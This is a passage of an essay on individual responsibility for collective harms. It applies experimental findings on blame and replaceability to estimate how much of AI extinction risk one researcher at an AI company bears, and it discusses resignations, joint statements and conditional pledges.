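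In *Excuse My Behavior*, Danzer and Holzmann (2025) surveyed 2,414 Germans to find out why the earlier results conflict. In one question, participants chose between a flight from Munich to Paris and a train that cost €25 more but produced 24 kilograms of carbon dioxide instead of 180. Some read that someone else might take the flight if they didn't, while others read that their seat might stay empty and go to waste. A random fifth of the participants had one of their choices carried out, as either a payment to them or a donation to a climate charity. According to the preliminary results, both excuses led people to choose the more polluting option more often, and the one about waste had the larger effect.

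The two excuses rest on opposite predictions, one that another passenger will take the seat and the other that nobody will. If both work, people may be looking for permission more than calculating what difference they would make.

In a famous 2013 study by Falk and Szech, 45.9% of people would kill a mouse for €10 when deciding alone, but 75.9% would do so in a market. Falk and Szech attributed the gap to the market, but that interpretation has not held up. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir repeated the study and found a similar gap, which they traced to repetition. People in the market had decided several times, while those deciding alone had decided once. When both groups repeated the decision, the gap disappeared.

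That criticism doesn't apply to the groups of eight, because everyone there chose once in the first round. But the mouse result isn't very strong by itself. If acting in a group had no effect, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in 25. The charity experiment, which found a larger gap with different stakes, makes the mouse result more convincing.

### From ten euros to a catastrophe

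Falk and colleagues describe the choice with a simple model. Let p be the chance, as a person sees it, that their choice is decisive, and let c be the amount of money that would just make up for having the mice's deaths on their conscience. Someone who cares only about consequences will take the €10 if

p × c ≤ €10.

The researchers estimated that people valued the lives of eight mice at about €71 on average. A person with that valuation would take the money if they thought their choice had less than about a 14% chance of deciding whether the mice died. Someone who knew that the true chance was 1 in 480 would refuse only if they valued the mice's lives at more than about €4,800.

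With eight billion lives at stake, even a one-in-ten-million chance of being decisive means 800 expected deaths, which few people would accept for a salary. So someone who reasoned like the average subject could take the €10 and still refuse to work on a dangerous AI system. Real people may not be so consistent. Enormous stakes might make them more careful, or they might treat one in ten million as zero.

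Laboratory experiments also leave out much of what surrounds a real job. The subjects in the mouse experiment collected their pay in sealed envelopes, so even the person handing it over didn't know what they had chosen. An AI researcher has colleagues, a reputation and several years to reconsider. These conditions could make the excuse harder to maintain, or easier if all the colleagues use it too.

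### How much blame observers give

Observers judging a group seem to consider how close each member came to deciding the outcome. Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012), in *Finding fault*, tested this with a game in which each player had to click a set number of times on a dot that jumped around the screen. In one version, a team of four players (A, B, C and D) won only if C, D and at least one of A and B succeeded.

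Suppose A fails and the team loses. Chockler and Halpern's formula gives A less responsibility the more other results would have to change before A's failure was decisive. If only C succeeded, only D's result would have to change, so A's score is 1/2. If only B succeeded, three results would have to change, because C and D would have to succeed and B would have to fail. A's score is then 1/4. Observers did blame A more in the first case. Three people failed each time, so if observers had divided the blame equally, A would have received a third of it in both cases.

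In *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) then had 40 people rate A's responsibility in a wider range of team games. In one set of games with the same rules, A's average rating was 48 when two other results would have had to change before A could change the outcome, 58 when one would have, and between 82 and 90 when A was decisive. The formula gives 1/3, 1/2 and 1 for these cases. Observers gave A less responsibility when A couldn't have changed the outcome alone, but still more than half as much as when A was decisive.

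In other games, observers' judgments were the opposite of what the formula predicted. Suppose all four players fail. If one success would have been enough to win, A could have saved the team, and the formula gives A a responsibility of 1, as it does each of the others. If the team needed all four to succeed, A's failure would have mattered only if the other three had succeeded, so the formula gives A 1/4. But observers held A more responsible when the team needed all four.

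Lagnado and colleagues explain this by criticality, meaning how important a player looks before anyone has acted. A player the team can't win without is fully critical, while four players who could each win the game alone are each a quarter critical. The formula's correlation with people's ratings was 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect match. Adding criticality raised it to 0.90, although the combined model also had an adjustable weight that helped it fit. Asking only whether A was decisive did almost as well, at 0.74 alone and 0.89 with criticality. The formula and this simpler test gave such similar predictions for these games that the experiment could hardly distinguish them. *Making a positive difference* (Gerstenberg, Lagnado and Zultan, 2023) again found a close link between how critical people think a group member is and how they think about responsibility.

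The groups with the mice resemble the team that needed all four players, because the mice survived only if all eight people refused the money. If five people took it, Chockler and Halpern's formula gives each of them 1/5. But every person's refusal was necessary to save the mice, so observers who judged them like the players would hold each of them highly responsible. The people choosing found it easier to excuse themselves in exactly this situation. (The comparison is a loose one, since missing a dot isn't wrong and killing mice for money arguably is.)

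None of this shows that the observers are right. In an earlier game, players had to guess the number of triangles in a complicated figure, and in one version the team lost if anybody was off by more than two. People put more blame on a player who was off by four than on one who was off by three, although either error was enough to make the team lose. They may have been judging how well each person played instead of what each person caused. If they were confusing the two, a formula that matched their ratings perfectly would reproduce the confusion.

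Experiments with stories about AI suggest that blame can also depend on who else is in the story. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), adding a developer lowered people's ratings of the human user but left their ratings of the AI largely unchanged. People still held the developer causally responsible when they thought the AI had the main role. They judged a developer who ignored safety tests for profit about the same as one who never ran any.

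### Somebody else's part of the system

Another excuse AI developers often give is that preventing the harm is somebody else's job. *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) is based on interviews, usually about an hour long, with 27 people who worked on AI at companies and universities and on open-source projects. Widder and Nafus recruited them through public email addresses, existing contacts, paid services and referrals, and all but one were men. This sample can show what developers say about responsibility, but not how common each view is.

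The participants readily agreed that AI could do harm, but they usually thought someone elsewhere in the chain should deal with it. One who worked on general-purpose tools compared himself to a manufacturer of pipe-making equipment whose customer turns the pipes into gun barrels, and said, "I didn't make the gun." An engineer who built translation demos from existing components thought the client who deployed the service was ultimately responsible. Closer to the users, the technical lead of a company making virtual-reality software for defence clients was glad that program managers kept him away from customers. He was also uneasy about depending on Facebook's platform, which he didn't trust.

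Widder and Nafus thought the translation engineer was stating what he took to be facts rather than making excuses. He may have been partly right, because a client usually knows more about how people will use a product than the author of one component does. But *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) points out that an update to an underlying model can introduce new errors into a client's product without the client knowing or being able to undo it. The client can't prevent those errors alone, so nobody will prevent them if everyone further up the chain relies on the client.

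Not all developers think this way. In *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), which draws partly on interviews from 2021 and 2023, one participant described AI systems as "bits on bits on bits on bits", with responsibility spread among them. But others, including some developers, held developers responsible because only they know how the systems work. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated how responsible different groups were for addressing 24 risks. They rated developers of general-purpose AI highly or primarily responsible for addressing nearly all of them, and rated those who govern AI similarly. These ratings concern who should address the risks, so we can't infer from them whom the experts would blame afterwards.

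The chain that Widder and Nafus describe runs mostly between organisations, and they note that the biggest companies build and release their own systems. A researcher at such a company can't so easily point to an unknown client. But work inside a company can be divided in much the same way. One participant said his normal week had no time set aside for responsible AI and nobody above him had told him to worry about it. Another learned from an announcement that executives had cancelled two of his team's large contracts on ethical grounds. He agreed with the decision but regretted having no part in it.

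Some participants did act on their doubts. A client asked one engineer's team for software to track garment workers' movements. When the engineer watched the client's videos of people working from six in the morning until nine at night, she realised that the software would report them for taking breaks. Nobody on the team wanted the project, so they kept putting it off until the client gave up. Glover objected that this sort of deliberate slowness meant living a lie, but the team had to keep it up for only one project. It also helped that none of the engineer's colleagues was eager to do the work instead.

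## The methods applied to one AI researcher among thousands

The engineers who stalled their client's project were one small team, whereas a leading AI company has thousands of employees and plenty of other people who would like to join them. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million*, 2026). OpenAI had about 4,500 in March and planned to have about 8,000 by the end of the year (Fortune, 2026). These totals include salespeople and lawyers and leave out Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese companies, so they give only a rough idea of how many people work on making AI more capable.

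Many of these people are worried about where the work is going. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement with 1,171 signatories, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Nolan (2026) reports more than 1,300 signatories by September in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

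That month Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), wrote that he thinks AI has a greater than 10% chance of killing all humans within the next decade. He added that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Others are less alarmed. The security researcher Artem Dinaburg regards the recent cases of AI systems breaking into other companies' computers as mostly security incidents (quoted in Hall, 2026, *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*). In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe.

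AI agents also do some of the work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August interactive AI agents there worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. If we divided responsibility by hours worked, the employees would bear a seventh of it, and the company could shrink that share by running more agents. It makes more sense to count what an agent does as part of the contribution of whoever set it to work, which makes each person's contribution larger. Wilmers and colleagues also found that human attention now limits how much the agents get done, so a researcher who resigns may leave several agents with nobody to direct them.

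### Which structure fits?

If the catastrophe comes from one decisive system, it resembles a threshold case. *Pacing the Frontier* raises a similar concern, that progress could accelerate sharply once AI can do AI research. Thousands of people's work would have led to that point, and much of it would probably have been unnecessary for the disaster.

A race between companies looks more like pre-emption. If Anthropic stopped, OpenAI or Google might build a similar system some months later, and within each company a new employee can take over from an old one. A researcher therefore has two layers of backup. Suppose that the company recovers 85.5% of the lost work when a researcher leaves, as in the earlier illustration, and that rivals would bring back four fifths of any danger the company avoided. The part of the researcher's contribution to the danger that really goes away is

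0.145 × 0.2 = 0.029,

or about 3%. Even two layers of backup don't reduce it to zero.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a catastrophe that could happen without any single AI system being decisive. Governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes and buy things. As AI takes over more of what people do, institutions need them less, and people could gradually lose their influence without anyone planning it. No single AI product noticeably reduces anyone's control over their life, much as each of the Harmless Torturers adds only an unnoticeable amount to their victims' pain.

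But the torturers' victims end up in agony and know it, whereas people who had slowly lost control of their institutions might disagree about whether they had lost anything. It would also be much harder to say what part the researchers had played, because the contributors would include every firm that replaced its staff with AI and every customer who preferred the cheaper service. The calculations below fit the decisive system and the race better than they fit this gradual loss of control.

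### One researcher in 10,000

This section assumes that 10,000 researchers contribute equally, that 8.2 billion people are alive, and that there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone. Under these assumptions, the expected number of deaths is 820 million, and the methods give the following results for one researcher.

| Method | Extra assumption | Result for one researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | None | 82,000 expected deaths |
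| Expected harm | The researcher's work raises the risk by one in ten million | 820 expected deaths |
| Counterfactual difference | Someone else would do exactly the same work | 0 |
| Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility | 5,000 researchers would be enough | 1/5,001 if the catastrophe happens |

The 82,000 is an average, and it equals what each researcher adds only if the risk rises in proportion to the number of researchers, so that each adds one in 100,000. If other people would have created a 4% risk anyway, the 10,000 researchers together add only six percentage points, and the average falls to 49,200. If the catastrophe happens, an equal share is 820,000 deaths, because the death toll is no longer multiplied by the 10% risk.

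The figure of 820 expected deaths assumes that the researcher adds one in ten million to the risk. Nobody can measure that, but the effect of a larger group is easier to judge. If each researcher adds that much on average, losing a thousand of them, a tenth of the field, would lower the risk from 10% to 9.99%. Someone who thinks it would fall to 9.9% should use one in a million instead, which gives 8,200 expected deaths. Starting from the equal share and keeping the 3% that survives both layers of backup gives about 2,400. All these figures assume that the catastrophe would kill everyone, and they count only people now alive. Using the survey's 5% instead of Hubinger's 10% would halve the equal share and the 2,400 but not change the 820, which doesn't depend on the total risk.

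The last figure in the table means that 5,000 other people would have had to stop before this researcher's choice became decisive. It can't be read as a number of deaths, because multiplying 1/5,001 by 8.2 billion gives about 1.6 million deaths per researcher, and the total for all 10,000 researchers would be nearly twice as many deaths as there are people. Chockler and Halpern's separate measure of blame would be about a tenth as large, or 1/50,000, if assessed beforehand, when the chance of catastrophe is 10%.

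The 820 and the 1/5,001 also can't both apply to somebody who knows all the facts, because if the other 9,999 researchers are certain to carry on, one resignation changes nothing. The 820 applies to somebody who doesn't know where the threshold is or what the others will do. No real researcher knows either, and the 820 is the only figure in the table that could help one decide whether to resign.

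### Senior staff, junior staff and people who lower the risk

Researchers don't contribute equally. A chief scientist who decides what a thousand people work on might change the risk by one in 10,000, or 820,000 expected deaths. A new graduate in the same building might change it by one in a billion, or about eight expected deaths. Dividing the deaths equally among researchers would assign 82,000 to each of them, and dividing by hours worked would hardly distinguish the two, since both probably work long hours.

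How easily each person can be replaced may widen the gap. Junior people now make up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hires, and Wilmers and colleagues found that its hiring managers increasingly want judgement and autonomy more than skill at carrying out a plan. If agents can do much of what a new graduate does, the company loses little when one leaves. Someone with unusually good judgement about which experiments to run is harder to replace. Senior people also seem to have less excuse for not knowing about the danger. Nolan reports that Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote that employees are more concerned the more senior they are.

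How much one employee matters also depends on the type of work. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure and $3.2 billion on staff, according to EconoTimes' account of its filing. If the supply of chips limits progress, losing one researcher may hardly slow the company down. But a researcher who finds a way to train the same model with half the chips has in effect doubled the company's supply, at least until rivals find the same method. A salesperson brings in money, some of which buys more chips.

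Work that makes AI safer can have negative expected harm. A researcher who lowers the risk by one in ten million saves 820 people in expectation. Equal shares can't represent this. If the safety researcher is on the list of 10,000, the method assigns 82,000 deaths to someone who has made deaths less likely. To take safety researchers off the list, we would first have to know whether their work raises or lowers the risk, which is what we were trying to find out.

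It can be hard to tell whether a researcher raises or lowers the risk. Suppose a safety researcher's discoveries lower it by three in ten million but also make the company's products more reliable, so the company earns more, trains larger models and raises the risk by two in ten million. On net, the researcher saves 820 people in expectation. If the second effect is four in ten million instead, the same work causes 820 deaths in expectation. No one knows either effect precisely enough to tell these cases apart.

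Work that probably reduces the danger can still raise the expected number of deaths. One Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable thinks that this work reduces the danger overall, but gives about a 25% chance that it is a terrible mistake. At those odds, the work raises the expected number of deaths if it would cause more than three times as many deaths in the bad case as it would prevent in the good case, because 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × 1.

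### "The normal excuse"

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies much of today's AI, left Google in 2023 and told the *New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work. He consoled himself with what he called "the normal excuse," that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't.

This is the counterfactual test, and Hinton is an unusual person to rely on it. He worked on neural networks for decades, including long periods when most of the field thought they were a dead end, so there was no queue of equally good applicants for his place. Others would probably have got there in the end. But if his work brought dangerous AI forward by one year, and there is a 10% chance that everyone dies when it arrives, that cost 820 million years of life in expectation. (It would also have brought any benefits forward by a year, so the delay might not have been worth having.)

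Hinton's much better excuse is that he didn't know. He told the same newspaper that he had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or more. For a new employee at an AI company today, there may really be a hundred people who could do the job just as well, but the employee can't easily claim ignorance, because their own bosses have signed statements about the danger.

### A small share, and a limit on the whole risk

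Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years before resigning, used to imagine himself as a physicist on the Manhattan Project, watching the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in horror and knowing that he had "some small share of the responsibility". He was describing the imagined physicist, not his own work at OpenAI, but the phrase suggests dividing up the harm.

Equal division works badly here. The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak, and the two bombs killed between 110,000 and 210,000, so each worker's equal share is about one or two deaths. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the bombs, gets the same share as a canteen cook. The physicist in the nightmare is horrified by what happened to the two cities, and it is hard to believe that a share of one or two deaths explains his horror.

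Saunders thinks that even a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the world is probably too high a risk to take, and he applies this limit to the whole undertaking rather than to each participant's share. Hubinger's estimate is more than a hundred times that limit. Saunders also wants the benefits of a risky decision to exceed the harms by a wide margin, perhaps ten to one, because the calculation may contain mistakes. A researcher who thinks their work will cause 820 expected deaths and prevent 900 would pass a simple test of expected harm but fail Saunders' test.

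This is a sensible precaution for people whose salaries and friendships depend on the answer. Saunders thinks leaving is the safest default when employees find they can't live up to their principles, for instance because managers keep information from them or nobody can hold the people in charge to account. His rule protects people from talking themselves into something terrible, but following it may not make the terrible thing any less likely. Joseph Rotblat, whom he admires, left the Manhattan Project once it was clear that Germany wouldn't get the bomb, and the others finished building one without him.

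### Joining a company that might do harm

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent about seven years at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, announced in 2025 that he was moving to Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models. He put the probability that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, thought there was a serious chance that Anthropic would play an important part in that, and said that everyone who works there should face this directly.

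He joined anyway, mainly because of the difference he thought he could make. He believes Anthropic probably does more good than harm, since he thinks the industry would be worse without it. But he doesn't think his decision depends on that. He says that, as a first approximation, an employee strengthens whatever the company is doing, so working for a harmful company is usually harmful. One person's work there can still counteract the harm, and he thinks this is true of several safety researchers he knows.

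Carlsmith notes that to imagine the industry without Anthropic, we have to decide what its staff would be doing instead. If most would be at OpenAI or Google, removing Anthropic changes little except which company is ahead. If they would be working for governments or independent research groups, the industry might be slower and its critics better informed. The comparison requires thousands of replacement estimates, and even one is difficult to make.

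He also asks whether people should choose as they would want everyone who reasons like them to choose. He doesn't think Anthropic should stop on the grounds that it would be best if all the companies stopped, because some competitors say they would continue whatever anyone else did. Their choices aren't correlated with Anthropic's, so Anthropic can't treat its own decision as settling theirs. The block of researchers who will continue regardless of what the others do presents the same difficulty.

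A safety researcher's choice may be closely correlated with those of hundreds of others who have read and been persuaded by the same essays. Suppose 500 of them work at one company, and each lowers the risk by one in ten million, given that the other 499 are there. Together they lower it by one in 20,000. Suppose also that their presence reassures regulators and recruits, which lets the company move faster and raises the risk by one in 10,000, and that this effect wouldn't change noticeably if one of them left. Each researcher then saves 820 people in expectation by staying, even though the 500 together on balance raise the risk by one in 20,000, which amounts to 410,000 expected deaths.

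I've chosen these numbers to make the point, and others would favour staying.

Carlsmith worries that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who care most about safety, and says he is knowingly adding to the problem. But anyone who justifies a job by its marginal effect should also ask what everyone using that justification is doing as a group.

### Leaving, and saying why

Jacob Coxon came to the opposite conclusion. He was 27 and had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a huge amount of text. On 8 September 2026 he announced that he had resigned, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he was leaving the industry, and that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, but not fake.

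Coxon's resignation removed his labour and publicised his reasons. The first effect is probably small, since Anthropic can hire someone else, although it helps that he didn't go to a competitor. The second was unexpectedly large, and hiring a replacement won't undo it. Fortune (2026) reported that his post had over 150 million views within days, and Hubinger gave his estimate in reply to Coxon. Glover thought side effects like these were often the best reason to refuse a job.

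But the replacement argument also applies to warnings. As Nolan points out, several researchers had already left AI companies with similar warnings, and somebody else might have written the post that caught on. Hubinger and Marks also spoke out without resigning. Coxon added evidence that he meant his warning. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising its value.

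The shares raise a difficulty for Halpern's formula for blameworthiness, under which people are less to blame the more they would have had to give up to act differently. The employees with the most valuable shares would therefore seem to have the best excuse for staying. But losing even a few million dollars excuses very little if the formula's scale of sacrifices is large enough to include giving up one's life.

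### Holding every employee to account

In online arguments about AI risk, some critics say that nearly everyone at the big AI companies is contributing to the worst atrocity in history and is morally responsible for it. One critic compares AI with tobacco, which kills about eight million people a year, whereas AI could kill eight billion. Even if the chance of AI killing 8.2 billion people is 10%, the expected toll is 820 million, about ten times the 80 million people tobacco kills in a decade.

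But these are totals for industries, and the critics need some way to get from an industry's total to one employee's responsibility. They can't use the difference each employee makes, because it varies enormously and is sometimes negative. Their view is closer to Kutz's, that people are responsible for what a group does because they intended to do their part in it. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, similarly treats Hubinger's estimate as a threat by the company, not just one employee's forecast.

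This works best against someone who shares Hubinger's estimate and trains more capable models anyway. It works less well against an engineer who has considered the arguments and thinks the risk is close to zero. An Anthropic employee made this objection, saying it is wrong to judge people by a calculation whose premises they reject, although failing to take the arguments seriously can still be a fault. A critic replied that people may be responsible for harm they didn't foresee. For example, someone who works hard for a company that turns out to be a fraud should help the customers it ruined.

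That is a duty to repair the damage, like the liability some courts impose without fault, and it doesn't show that the employee deserves blame. It also presupposes that there are survivors to help. An extinction would leave none, so employees who accept such a duty would have to act on it in advance.

Some of the critics want people to shun AI researchers, partly so that fewer will take the jobs. If this worked, employers would find it harder to fill a vacancy, which would make the replacement excuse less true. But it could also backfire, as when an alignment researcher at OpenAI replied that comparisons with Nazi officials made him less willing to talk to the people making them. Whether stigma reduces the danger is a separate question from whether anyone deserves it, and it might hurt safety researchers as much as anyone else.

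### What changes when people act together

If 5,000 of the 10,000 researchers are enough to cause a catastrophe, preventing it takes at least 5,001 refusals. Even if all 1,171 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* had been researchers and had resigned on the day they signed, 8,829 would have remained. The signatories asked for a way to slow the whole industry, because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They didn't offer to resign, and the statement doesn't commit them to anything.

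A joint statement can show people what their colleagues think. A researcher with private doubts may assume that nearly everyone else is content to carry on. Once more than a thousand colleagues have signed, the researcher knows that many others have doubts and that their colleagues know this too. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that Coxon also called on other employees to rethink their work, but one person's appeal can't show how many would respond.

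This matters because outsiders can't tell "I'll carry on whatever you do" from "I'll stop if you do" while everyone is carrying on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's filing to list on the stock market as saying that it won't slow down alone and that the whole industry would have to. If every company takes that position, each can truthfully blame the others for the race. But companies that would stop if the others did can agree to stop together, which is impossible with a company that would never stop. A chief executive's signature is some evidence of which kind of company it is, but signing commits the company to little until there is an agreement to sign.

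Employees could go further with a conditional pledge, in which each promises to stop work if at least 5,000 others promise the same. Signers would risk little unless enough people joined, so nobody would have to give up a career for a refusal that failed. If exactly 5,001 signed, each signature would be decisive because the pledge wouldn't take effect without it, whereas a single resignation isn't tied to anyone else's.

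The employers would then try to replace them. Even a refusal by all 10,000 would fail if employers could recover at least half of the work. But a company that can fill one post within a month probably can't fill thousands at once, particularly if its competitors are trying to do the same. A law covering every company would deal with replacement more directly, because it would also bind the new recruits. That is a good reason for the signatories to have addressed a government.

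Any such refusal also works only while the companies need people. At Anthropic, agents already work more hours than employees do, but employees still have to direct them and check the results. If agents could do the work of 5,000 researchers with nobody directing them, all 10,000 researchers could refuse and the catastrophe would still happen. Each researcher's excuse that refusing makes no difference would then be true, partly because of the work they did when refusing still made a difference.
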